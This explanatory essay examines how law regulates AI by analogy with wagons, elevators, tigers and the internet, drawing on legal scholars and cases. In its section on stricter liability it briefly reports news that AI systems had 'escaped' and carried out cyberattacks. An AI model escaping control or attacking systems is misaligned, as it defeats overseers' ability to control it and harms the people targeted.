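# Regulating AI by analogy with older technologies: when it helps and when it misleads

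## What a legal analogy is and why new technologies call for one

Regulation by analogy is the practice of governing a new technology with law made for an older one, on the ground that the two are alike in some way that matters. Courts have done this with railways, software and the internet, and lawmakers now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). A lawyer argues that a chatbot is a product, like a toaster. A minister proposes an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. A senator warns that legislators let social media grow without rules and should not do the same with AI. Each argues that a new thing (the target) should be treated like a familiar thing (the source) because the two share a feature. People disagree about how far to trust such arguments, and the disagreement matters in practice because the choice of comparison often settles which rules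 a company must obey and who pays when something goes wrong.

### Statutes, precedents and the common law

Legislatures make law by passing statutes, such as acts of Congress. In England, the United States and other countries with a common law tradition, judges have also made much of the law by deciding disputes and giving reasons for their decisions. This judge-made law is called common law. Contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) developed mainly in this way. A doctrine is a body of rules that courts have developed on one subject, such as when a careless person must pay for the harm they cause.

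Legal analogies build on precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* defines a precedent as a court's decision on a disputed point of law. A later court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. In France and other civil law countries, judges officially only apply comprehensive legal codes, but in practice they also consider earlier decisions.

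When a statute is vague, courts settle its meaning through precedent. A teaching page from Louisiana State University uses a hypothetical addictive drug called Zoneout as an example. If Congress bans Zoneout outright, the courts have little to decide. If Congress instead forbids prescribing "dangerous drugs", a court must decide when Zoneout is dangerous. It might be dangerous for a patient with stress at work, but not for one with severe anxiety during cancer treatment. Rulings accumulate until doctors know when they can prescribe it, though Congress can override those rulings with a new statute. A new technology can make a clear statute vague even though its wording hasn't changed.

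A court has a precedent when an earlier ruling covers the facts of the case before it. If the ruling doesn't cover those facts but they look similar, the court has only an analogy, which a judge weighs by its strength along with everything else and is not bound to follow. The strength of an analogy also depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. So nobody can say whether AI is "like" a medicine or a printing press without knowing which rule is at stake.

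How broadly one describes the source also matters. In a well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The ruling can be described as being about drinks, about things people consume, or about any article that can injure if its maker is careless. The broadest description covers many machines that the court had never heard of.

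### A car full of whisky

The parts of an analogy are easiest to see in a case where a judge rejected one. An 1864 statute let officers seize liquor that people took into "Indian country", the lands set apart for Native American tribes. The government could keep the liquor and the "boats, teams [of draught animals], wagons, and sleds" that had carried it. Half a century later, a Montana man named Pablo took whisky into Indian country by car, and the government went to court to claim the car.

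Its case was an analogy. The source was the wagon, which was subject to forfeiture, the target was the car, and the shared feature was that both carry goods by road. People tend to leave out the fourth part of an analogy, which is the reason the shared feature matters to the rule. Here, Congress wanted to keep liquor out and presumably went after vehicles because the risk of losing a wagon would deter smugglers, and the risk of losing a car would deter them too.

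In *United States v. One Automobile*, the federal judge, Bourquin (1916), refused to extend the rule to cars. He reasoned that in 1864 "wagon" meant a plain road vehicle pulled by animals. The word did not cover even every horse-drawn vehicle, since Congress had often distinguished wagons from carts and carriages, and the word "teams" also suggested animal power. Cars were "the antipodes of wagons" in structure and propulsion. It made no difference that whisky does the same harm however it arrives, because a court must find Congress's intent in the language of the statute rather than in the harm Congress was trying to stop.

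In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the American law professors Crootof and Ard use the case to show how much the outcome depends on the way a judge reads the statute. A judge who follows the text looks at how the vehicle moves, and concludes that the government can't take the car. A judge who follows the purpose looks at whether the vehicle carries liquor, and concludes that it can. Both judges can be right about cars and wagons and still disagree about which trait is legally relevant, or "legally salient" in Crootof and Ard's term, which is the basis of their test for analogies. The relevant trait also changes from rule to rule. That cars and wagons both have four wheels might matter a lot to a law on axles but not at all to a law on speed.

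Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, an Australian study of law and technical change, favours reading a rule by its purpose. A judge who does so is more likely to reach the result that the rule's makers would have chosen if they had foreseen the invention. That seems right for Pablo's car, but the textual reading looks less harmful given how soon Congress changed the law. On 2 March 1917, a little over three months after the ruling, it added "automobiles or any other vehicles or conveyances". Later that month officers seized a Buick in Oklahoma, and Campbell (1917), in *United States v. One Buick Roadster Automobile*, upheld the forfeiture.

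Congress's 1917 law also let the government take a vehicle whoever owned it, which courts could not have achieved by reading "wagon" to include cars. Pablo had been buying his car on instalments, and the seller, who still owned it, knew nothing about the whisky. Bourquin had held, as a separate ground, that the old statute did not cover an innocent owner's property. So even if a car had counted as a wagon, the government could have taken only Pablo's share in it. Campbell called the new rule harsh but thought that the evil required it, because hundreds of smugglers had taken to cars, which held large quantities of liquor and helped them evade detection. On his account, cars were a worse problem than wagons, and an analogy would only have put them under the same rule.

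### What technical change does to law

Most inventions give lawyers no trouble. Bennett Moses remarks that the electric can opener required no change in the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns. But some inventions let people do things they could not do before, and Bennett Moses finds that these lead to the same four problems in fields as different as transport and fertility medicine.

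One is a need for special laws. Railways endangered their workers and the towns they ran through, and a government faced with that sort of thing may ban or restrict the technology, or set up an agency to watch over it. (It may also subsidise it, as governments did with railways.)

Another is uncertainty about what the existing law requires. Illinois courts had to decide whether a railway line was more like a public road or private property, because the answer affected who was liable when trains hit animals. They treated it as a public road in one case and as private property in a later one, and the railway won both times. In Tennessee, a divorced couple fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the mother. The state's supreme court eventually held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests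 instead.

New technology can also make an existing rule too wide or too narrow. Courts used to accept a business record without hearing its author only if, among other things, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. But computers routinely overwrite their records, and the copy that reaches court is a print-out made for the trial. Applied strictly, the rule excluded good evidence, so many courts altered it.

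Finally, a rule may go out of date because the facts behind it have changed. Some American states once let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Fencing was expensive, so the rule kept the range open. Barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, and the rule no longer had that effect.

Better drafting cannot prevent all ambiguity, because new technology can make a clear word unclear. Someone writing a statute in 1800 had no reason to define "mother". The word became ambiguous only when in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child.

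Analogy helps with some of the four problems more than others. It is the natural tool for resolving uncertainty, and it can stretch a rule that is too narrow. If a rule is already too broad, or the reason for it no longer holds, extending it to another technology makes the problem worse. Where a technology needs special laws, analogy can suggest models for them but cannot settle what they should be.

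Crootof and Ard further divide uncertainty about existing law into gaps and overlaps. In a gap, it is unclear whether any law applies. US federal gun control, for example, mainly regulates the sale and transfer of weapons, but a person who prints a gun at home for private use neither buys nor sells one. In an overlap, several laws apply and may conflict. American regulators have treated cryptocurrency as a currency, a security and a commodity, and each classification carries different duties.

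People can often describe the same technology as either a gap or an overlap in the law. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from a colleague, in which a world has one set of laws for houses and another for boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. Lawmakers who see an overlap have to choose between the two sets of laws or combine them, while those who see a gap have to write a law for houseboats. People who want new law therefore have a reason to talk about gaps, and people who want to avoid it have a reason to talk about overlaps.

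AI resembles several things that the law already regulates. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the distribution of power, describes how AI appears variously as a tool under product liability, as infrastructure under safety rules and as an intermediary under the rules for online platforms. According to the paper, Chinese policy has treated AI as a strategic industry, as information infrastructure and as a channel for content.

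### Three uses of analogy in AI policy

"Analogy" covers several different things in the debate about AI, and they call for different degrees of likeness.

Extending a legal rule means applying it to a technology that the rule's makers did not have in mind. Crootof and Ard ask whether a speed limit written for human drivers should bind a self-driving car. If the limit exists because people react slowly, perhaps it should not. If it exists to save fuel or cut pollution, it should. The car and the software are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on whether the new technology resembles the old one in the respect that the rule is about.

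Borrowing a regime means copying the institutions and procedures of another regulated field. The European Union's AI Act, for example, draws on risk management from product safety law, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Borrowing requires more similarity than an extension does, and a different kind. An inspection system works because inspectors can find what they inspect and know what a safe one looks like. Copying that system for AI requires those conditions to hold for AI too.

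Drawing a historical lesson requires the least similarity between the old technology and the new one. People who say "Do not repeat social media" are criticizing legislators for waiting until the companies were large and users' habits were fixed, and they need not think that a language model resembles a social network. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* makes a similar point about nuclear history, which can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss without the close similarity needed to copy a policy. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is also informative. But such lessons rarely settle what to do. A legislator can agree that the law came too late for social media and still not know what an AI law should contain.

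Judges are mostly limited to the first of these uses. A court has to decide the dispute in front of it under existing law, and it cannot set up an inspectorate or a licensing scheme. Crootof and Ard note that the distinction between applying law and making it is less clear in common law, where a judge who extends an old rule to new facts has in effect made a new rule for later cases. But a judge may not rewrite a statute, and Bourquin thought that calling a car a wagon would amount to doing so. A legislature can use analogy in all three ways. It can leave an old rule to be extended or add the new technology to it by name, as Congress did in 1917. It can also copy a regime from elsewhere, or act early because it regrets having acted late in the past.

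Bennett Moses largely trusted agencies to adapt the law to new technologies, because an agency with technical staff can revise its rules faster than a legislature can, and because American courts at the time generally deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so judges there now have a larger role in deciding how old statutes apply to new technologies.

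### The positions and what divides them

One camp would mostly extend general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which applies whatever the technology. Its best-known text is a 1996 lecture by the American judge Frank Easterbrook. An opposing camp wants bespoke law, written for AI. Many of its members are exceptionalists, who think a technology can differ so much from earlier ones that it needs its own rules or even its own field of law. A third group distrusts analogies until they have passed a test, and doubts that "Is AI exceptional?" is a good question to start from. In keeping with this view, the textbook *Technology Law* (2025) uses a method that starts with the legal uncertainties a technology raises, whether it is new or old, and omits the question "What is new?"

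The camps disagree about whether the striking features of AI are also legally relevant. A chatbot that talks like a person is new, but that may not matter under the law of fraud or defective products. They also disagree about who should fit the law to AI. Courts move case by case and only after someone has sued, while legislatures and agencies can act beforehand but may be guessing. Finally, they disagree about which mistakes are easier to undo. Congress took about three months to add cars to the whisky law. Much of the argument is about whether anyone could correct a bad analogy for AI, or a bad AI statute, as quickly.

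## The case for extending general law

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) compares the law of property in cyberspace to the law of the horse. People sue over horse sales, horse races and kicks from horses, but a law school course built from these cases would leave students with a poor grasp of contracts and torts. To understand the law about horses, he argues, they should study property, torts and commercial dealings in general, with a few horse cases among the rest. Likewise, lawyers who want good law for computer networks should first work out good law on intellectual property and then apply it to networks.

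Easterbrook also expected whatever he knew about networks to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong. Even the law on photocopying was still unsettled. US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use", but one appeals court had just held that a company's researchers went beyond it when they copied journal articles. In an earlier case, another court had ruled the other way, and the Supreme Court had split four to four. If lawyers could not settle the rules for a machine that everyone understood, they had little chance with networks that kept changing.

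Easterbrook generally advised doing nothing, but he did want clearer rules, property rights where none existed, and institutions that would help people bargain over those rights. Internet addresses, for example, went to whoever asked first, so a voter who typed in clinton96.org found a satire of the president's campaign. Easterbrook would have let people bid for addresses and resell them. He also favoured giving authors the right to control electronic transmission of their work, because a mistake in that direction is easy to undo. If free distribution turns out to be best, authors can permit it. But if the law gives the right to the public and a fee would have been better, it is very hard for authors to get the right back by contract.

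That is a good answer to the question of which mistakes are easier to correct, but it depends on people being able to deal with one another. A pedestrian whom a self-driving car hits never had the chance to bargain with its maker. For accidents, someone has to decide what the maker owes, and Easterbrook's argument about property doesn't help much with that. (Lawrence Lessig, another American legal scholar, soon replied that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general about regulation.)

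### Why old law can outlast new machines

In *Against Cyberlaw*, Sommer (2000) explains why general rules might last. Law mostly governs what people do to and with each other, and a machine affects the law only by changing how people do this. Car crashes are the typical tort case, yet nobody calls tort law "the law of the automobile". Sommer shows that oil and gas law, an apparent exception, is really property law. Landowners need special rules about who owns the oil that comes up because it seeps across the boundaries between estates. If estates were large enough, ordinary property law would do.

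Sommer also distrusts laws based on forecasts. In the 1950s people expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter" and electronic payments to replace cheques. A company that bets on the wrong future goes bankrupt, but a bad statute can stay in force for years. He prefers the example of the American rules on bank wire transfers. Their drafters published them in 1989, when more than a century of transfers by cable had established a practice they could write down.

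Sommer does allow that an industry, unlike a technology, can support its own body of law, as shipping and banking do. This concession mattered little for the internet of 2000, since online gambling and nationwide garage sales had little in common. It may matter more for AI, because the few companies that train the largest models look rather like an industry, even if the countless businesses that use those models do not. One could therefore accept most of Sommer's argument and still want a special law for the developers.

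Richard Epstein, a leading American scholar of private law, holds a stronger view. His essay "The Static Conception of the Common Law" (in *Change in the Common Law*, 1980) argues that the basic principles of law should stay the same while society changes. In his view, law exists to set the boundaries within which people make their own decisions, by settling who owns what, enforcing contracts and protecting everyone from aggression. People can adapt to new conditions more easily when those boundaries stay fixed. His examples include fraud and duress, since cheating or threatening someone is wrong for the same reason whatever tools are used. Epstein accepts that some rules become outdated, but thinks that lawyers greatly exaggerate how many.

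### Dickinson's case against new statutes

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies these ideas to AI most fully. Dickinson, who has written a book on torts with Epstein, argues that new technology rarely needs new law and that legislators who write it anyway usually do harm. In Dickinson's view, people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, and then legislate.

Elevators are one of his examples. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope. A brake caught the platform within inches. Three years later a department store installed a passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to use it. When accidents came to court, judges mostly applied ordinary negligence law, which required owners to take due care to make their elevators reasonably safe. Legislatures also added specific rules. Many states barred anyone under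 eighteen from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet a minute, just over two miles an hour. New York forbade women to operate elevators before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

These rules do sound silly, but Dickinson's account of the history is too one-sided. Other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he concedes that unwise safety standards are not his main worry. The general law of the time was not obviously adequate either. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. The ginger beer ruling later removed this obstacle in Britain. The law that Dickinson would now extend to AI is better than the law of 1895 partly because judges and legislators changed it.

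Dickinson's next argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out that the knowledge needed to plan a society is scattered among its members and that much of it is never written down. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would need to understand their sensors and software, how much risk people in each town will accept, and how the local weather affects the roads. Dickinson notes that official advice on moderate drinking keeps changing after a century of research, and doubts that anyone can do better with generative AI. A statute makes a guess legally binding, whereas courts wait for an actual dispute and hear evidence from two sides that each want to win.

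This is a good argument for acting late, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to judges. A court that decides whether a car's design was defective also has to weigh safety against cost, usually with less information than a legislature could collect. However, a court's mistakes affect fewer people than a legislature's unless other courts follow them.

Dickinson also expects large companies to capture the laws meant to restrain them, because they care more about the details than voters do and understand the technology better than officials. In 2018 California's legislature rushed through a privacy act to head off a stricter ballot measure that a property developer had paid for. Industry lobbyists helped soften the act, and big companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson describes the alternative to the status quo as "whatever Google might wish the law to be".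 Yet he grants that the act gave users meaningful new rights, which suggests that a partly captured law can be better than none. Mississippi's age checks for social media users are better evidence for his argument, because the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state rather than comply.

Finally, he argues that detailed rules go out of date and stay that way. American agencies have to analyse costs, invite comments and prepare for lawsuits before they change a regulation, so they often avoid changing it. Statutes have a similar problem. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, an anti-hacking law under which office workers came to risk liability for checking personal e-mail. He prefers broad standards such as reasonable care, which courts can apply to new situations.

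Standards have drawbacks too. Dickinson admits that most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit than a ban on unreasonable speed like the one Montana tried from 1995 to 1998. Broadly worded laws can also become outdated. Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but home video recorders and streaming still caused disputes it had not foreseen.

### Old doctrines applied to AI

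Dickinson's best evidence is the range of AI problems that existing law already covers. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. American defamation law requires that someone publish a false and damaging statement and be at fault, usually by being at least careless. It has never required a human author. A Georgia court applied defamation law to a phone company whose directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Following the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson concludes that an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it when it could have corrected it.

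Consumer law is a simpler case. A shop that invents a deadline to hurry its customers deceives them whether a salesman announces the deadline or a website counts down to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without proving that the seller meant to defraud anyone.

American agencies have also told companies that using AI does not excuse them from existing duties. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders may not make credit decisions with AI models too opaque to provide specific reasons. So extending general law to AI is not always lenient.

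Accidents are harder for general law to handle. If a self-driving car crashes because of a design flaw, product liability law covers the maker, and if a careless human was in control, negligence law covers the driver. But a car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody might be able to tell whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems was to blame. Dickinson admits that such a case strains existing doctrines, and describes several ways courts could respond.

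They could do nothing and let people insure themselves, or they could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as American law already does when an individual product has a manufacturing defect. They could also use the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it. In litigation over Toyotas that accelerated on their own, a judge used it to let the case continue even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug.

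More recently, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed counting an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems that do it. Suppose human drivers cause ten injuries per million miles and drive 90% of the miles, while AI systems drive the rest and cause five on average. Weighted by miles, the average is 9.5, so an AI system that causes eight injuries per million miles counts as reasonable. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 5.5 and the same system no longer meets the standard.

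Dickinson doesn't choose between these options, because he only wants to show that existing law has plenty of them. But the injured person gets nothing from the manufacturer under the first and full compensation under the second. Even if we call choosing between them an application of existing law, the decision is about as large as any a legislature would face in writing an AI liability act.

### The same premise, with stricter results

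Some people who want AI companies held more strictly to account also favor extending general law. In October 2026, after news reports that AI systems had "escaped" and carried out cyberattacks, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove complained that the law treats AI as an exception, letting AI companies avoid rules that apply to nearly everyone else. *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (Solove, 2026) compares these companies with the owners of the private tiger parks in a Netflix series. If a tiger gets out and mauls someone, people blame the keeper rather than the tiger, and the keeper is strictly liable, meaning that the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

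A month earlier, the law professor Zephyr Teachout had accused the industry of deliberately seeking that exemption. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she says the companies have asked for immunity from the antitrust laws against collusion, a federal agency that regulates only AI, and a bar on states enforcing their own laws. In her view, they use talk of catastrophe to argue that AI is too unusual for ordinary law. She thinks ordinary law already deters disasters, because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits. She argues that liability made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

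Teachout and Dickinson both object to Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of what others post. Dickinson objects that it gives online businesses protection that offline ones lack, and Teachout thinks it led technology investors to expect such protection. But Dickinson wants the law to let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm, while Solove asks why the law lets companies develop such dangerous systems with so few controls.

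Dickinson, Solove and Teachout all start from the premise that AI should get ordinary treatment, but they reach different conclusions because they compare AI to different things. Dickinson compares it to novels, comic books and elevators, which he says frightened people far more than they should have. Solove compares it to tigers, and Teachout to cars and drugs, all of which the law controls closely because they can kill people. If AI is similarly dangerous, ordinary treatment would include a good deal of regulation.

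Dickinson and Teachout also disagree about whether general law is enough. Dickinson thinks it usually makes a new statute unnecessary, whereas Teachout would strengthen private lawsuits and then add safety laws. Both fear regulatory capture, but Dickinson wants fewer laws for companies to shape, while Teachout wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that companies cannot avoid enforcement by winning over one federal agency.

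Solove's example fits the stricter version better than it fits the idea that old law is sufficient. He approves of the Big Cat Public Safety Act, which banned most private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos. Congress passed a law specifically for big cats because the existing rules, including strict liability, had not closed the parks.

### What general law leaves open

Courts extend general law largely by analogy, so this position does not avoid the uncertainties of analogy, though its supporters sometimes write as if it did. Stone (1936), then a justice of the US Supreme Court, explained in *The Common Law in the United States* that a common law decision controls later judgments in "like or analogous cases", and that general principles emerge only after many such decisions. A judge applying the law of dangerous animals to a chatbot that has behaved well for a year could compare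 it to a tiger or to a dog, and the choice would affect liability. The common law traditionally made the keeper of a tiger strictly liable in any event, but the owner of a dog only if the owner knew that it was dangerous.

Sommer gives a good example of an analogy that fails. Lawyers call a program that makes contracts an "electronic agent", as if it were a person acting for someone else. Suppose you send a friend to haggle over a book, and the friend agrees to pay five times the usual price. You owe the bookseller the money, but you may be able to sue your friend for carelessness. If a program makes the same bargain, you can't sue it. Sommer would look to the law of mistake instead, which is also general law. So a court that agrees with him about extending old law still has to work out which part applies.

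Dickinson's treatment of defamation has a similar gap. Volokh compares a company that leaves a known libel online with an owner who leaves defamatory graffiti on a wall. The owner can paint over the graffiti, but a language model generates each answer anew and may repeat the falsehood in other words after the company has blocked one version. A court would then have to decide what counts as continuing to publish it.

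Judges also have limited freedom to start from scratch when none of the comparisons fit. Sales (2025), a judge on the UK Supreme Court, argues that they must reason from established principles because they lack democratic authority. This restraint gives general law the stability Epstein wants, but it may leave a court with only the least bad analogy.

The other weakness is that common law needs an injured person who can sue and prove a case. In 1880 a New York court rejected a claim by a man who had fallen down an elevator shaft, because no evidence showed how the door came to be open. A person harmed by an AI system can be in much the same position. Under strict liability, that person would not have to prove carelessness, but would still have to prove that the system caused the injury. An applicant rejected by a model may not even know that a model was involved. The duty to give reasons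 for refusing credit helps with this, but it came from Congress rather than the courts.

Some harms may also be too large for the company to pay for. In its filing for a stock market listing, which Solove quotes, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This counts against Teachout's view that investors will avoid such risks, since Anthropic evidently expects them to buy the shares anyway.

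## The case for law written for the technology

The first people to demand a separate law for the internet wanted its users, rather than Congress, to write most of it. In *Law And Borders*, published in the same year as Easterbrook's lecture, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that governments should treat cyberspace as a distinct place and mostly let its users make the rules there.

Their argument starts with physical borders. A traveller who crosses one knows that different rules now apply, and the government on the other side has the power and some right to enforce them. Online, a message reaches Brazil as easily as Belgium, and the sender may not know where it went. A machine with a ".uk" address need not be in the United Kingdom. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over a foreign gambling site because a resident of the state could open it. Johnson and Post objected that, by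 the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate every American company with a website.

They proposed recognising another border, made of screens and passwords, which nobody crosses by accident. System operators and users would govern themselves behind it. Governments would defer to them, as they do to churches, clubs and stock exchanges, so long as their rules did not harm the vital interests of outsiders.

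In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied that people online are still people in one country dealing with people in another, as they had long done by post and telephone. He imagined a Seattle company that sells digital copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two anonymous e-mail addresses. One buyer lives in Singapore, where in the example the book is criminal pornography, and the other in London, where someone else owns the copyright. The conflict is awkward for the company but not new. The US Supreme Court had already applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers for conduct that was legal in England, because the conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Lawyers have a field called conflict of laws for deciding which country's rules apply.

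Goldsmith also distinguished default laws, which people can change by agreement, from mandatory laws, which bind them whatever they agree. Users can sensibly write their own default rules, for example on what a buyer gets if goods arrive late. But governments make mandatory laws largely to protect third parties, and an outsider defamed in a chat room never agreed to its rules. Johnson and Post made an exception for the vital interests of outsiders, but that exception covers much of what governments care about.

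Events have supported Goldsmith, since governments still regulate the internet country by country. But he argued only that national regulation of cyberspace was feasible and legitimate, not that it was wise. He also expected the internet to change regulation, as the telegraph and telephone had. So one can reject a separate jurisdiction for the internet and still think it needs some laws of its own.

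### Code as a regulator

Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook in a 1999 paper also called *The Law of the Horse*. His argument does not depend on treating cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction. Lessig said that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which is the way the physical world is built or, in cyberspace, the code.

His example was keeping pornography away from children. Offline, the law forbids shops to sell it to them. Norms help, because most people disapprove of selling it to children. So does the market, because magazines cost money and children have little. The architecture helps most, because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. On the internet of the 1990s, website operators could not see their visitors, and much of the material was free. The ban on sales to minors could stay unchanged and still protect far fewer children.

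A government that wants the old protection back can work on any of the four. Congress tried law alone with the Communications Decency Act of 1996, part of which the Supreme Court struck down on free speech grounds. Lessig suggested changing the code as well. Parents could set a browser to signal that its user was a child, and the law could require sites with adult material to respect the signal, so adults would not have to identify themselves.

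Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law's Imagined Scene*, credits Joel Reidenberg with the idea that technology itself regulates people, which he published shortly before Lessig did. One of Reidenberg's examples was the web browser. Unlike a magazine, it records what people read, even though no legislature decided that it should.

Kaminski then generalizes the idea to explain how technology upsets law. Lawmakers have a typical situation in mind when they write or interpret a rule, which Kaminski, borrowing a phrase from Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, calls the "imagined regulatory scene". In the scene behind the rules on photography, the camera is visible and often clicks, its owner is close enough to be embarrassed, and people who want privacy can put up a fence. The law could be fairly light because these conditions already prevented much unwanted photography. A drone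 can fly over the fence, and its operator may be too far away to shame. Drones are also cheap enough for many people to own.

The rules on photography have not become vague, so a court will find that they apply to drones, but they will protect people less than before. As with Bennett Moses's barbed wire example, analogy can't fix this, because the old rule already covers the new situation.

Kaminski also raises the objections that people who make this argument tend to assume the old balance was right, and that acting on it may stop the public from getting used to something harmless. An opponent can also ask why drones should need a new law if helicopters and hidden cameras did not. The argument does not always favour more regulation, either. For example, easy file sharing weakens a restraint on copyright infringers, but it also gives ordinary speakers an audience.

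### Robots and the trouble with essential qualities

In 2015 the law professor Ryan Calo extended the debate to robots in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. Calo calls a technology exceptional when its arrival "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve or replace an existing balance of values. The internet's essential qualities were connection, collaboration and control, while robots have three others. Embodiment means they act physically on the world, so a fault can injure someone as well as lose data. Emergence means their behaviour adapts, perhaps in ways nobody planned. Social valence means people respond to them as if they were alive.

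Each might strain the law. Negligence, for instance, usually covers only harm that someone could have foreseen, so it may be hard to apply when a machine's behaviour surprises its own maker. But Balkin, replying in the same year, thought it unhelpful to speak of a technology's "essential qualities" at all. People keep finding new uses for a technology, and a list of its qualities reflects only the uses known when the list was written. Calo, for example, listed social valence as a quality of robots, but most of the machines that people now confide in are chatbots, which have no bodies.

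But Balkin did not agree with Easterbrook. He had already warned in 2004 against treating a technology as important only if it is wholly new, because anyone who looks for a precedent will find one and may then conclude that nothing important has changed. He asked instead what a technology makes prominent that people used to overlook. Online platforms, for example, showed how far American free speech law had assumed that a few broadcasters would speak and many people would only listen.

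Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, goes further and tries to refute exceptionalism with history. If a technology's features drove legal change, the same invention should produce similar laws wherever it arrived, but Jones finds that it doesn't.

Snapshot cameras were still expensive in 1890, when, by American lawyers' usual account, they prompted the famous article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that created the right to privacy. A Kodak cost $25, plus $10 to develop a roll of a hundred pictures, and the one-dollar Brownie, which made cameras widely affordable, didn't come out until 1900. Britain had cameras too, but for most of the twentieth century it relied on the law of confidentiality, which protected information only within an existing relationship. In France, a Paris court had already sided with the novelist Alexandre Dumas in 1867 over photographs of him with his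 mistress, although he admitted selling the rights to them. The court held that someone who had consented to exposure could still withdraw that consent.

Countries also responded differently to computers. Sweden, Germany and France passed data protection laws in the 1970s aimed at automated processing. In 1973, an American government committee that studied computers recommended the same safeguards for computer files and paper ones. Congress then passed a law on federal agencies' records, but no general data protection law. Section 230 is also specific to the United States, though it is often cited as proof that the internet is special. Other countries have made platforms liable once they know about unlawful content.

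This is good evidence that a technology does not determine which law governs it. It is weaker evidence that new technology needs no new law, because courts or legislatures in Jones's cases usually did make new law. Their laws differed because they valued different things. The claim that AI is unprecedented is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer one AI statute to another.

### Rules made for an earlier kind of AI

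*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of AI, rather than AI and an older technology. It points out that policymakers spent a decade developing rules for systems that do one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, and now apply many of the same rules to general-purpose models, which developers train on vast amounts of text or images without a particular job in mind. A New Mexico bill, for example, covers AI that generates content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit score, such as income and debts, but no comparable list exists for a chatbot's answer.

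Wang and colleagues find four differences that matter for regulation. The most basic is the range of uses. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help someone make decisions about people, so one set of rules on discrimination, notice and explanation suits them all. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. These uses carry different risks. For example, a story may be unsuitable for children, and code may let in hackers. The uses mostly share technical traits of the model, such as its size and the computation that went into it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on those traits cover many uses but do little about any particular harm.

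General-purpose models are also harder to test. The developer of a credit model can set aside some past loans, have the model predict which borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. Anyone with the same data can repeat the test. A model used for many different tasks has no comparable set of correct answers. Developers use benchmarks instead, but the questions in them often differ from real work, and a model's behaviour changes with the prompts and further training it receives. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable "critical harm". Wang and colleagues argue that the bill had the wrong target, because harm depends on how people use a model.

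That seems too strong for some dangers. Testing whether a model could teach anyone to make a pathogen, for example, is informative whatever product the model ends up in. A high score is a warning, though a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a clever user may get more out of it than the testers did.

The third difference is that general-purpose models raise questions in areas of law that older systems seldom affected, including defamation, impersonation and the control of biological weapons. Experts in different areas disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Biosecurity officials take a precautionary approach, whereas copyright lawyers weigh authors' rights against fair use. Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI statute could work for every area.

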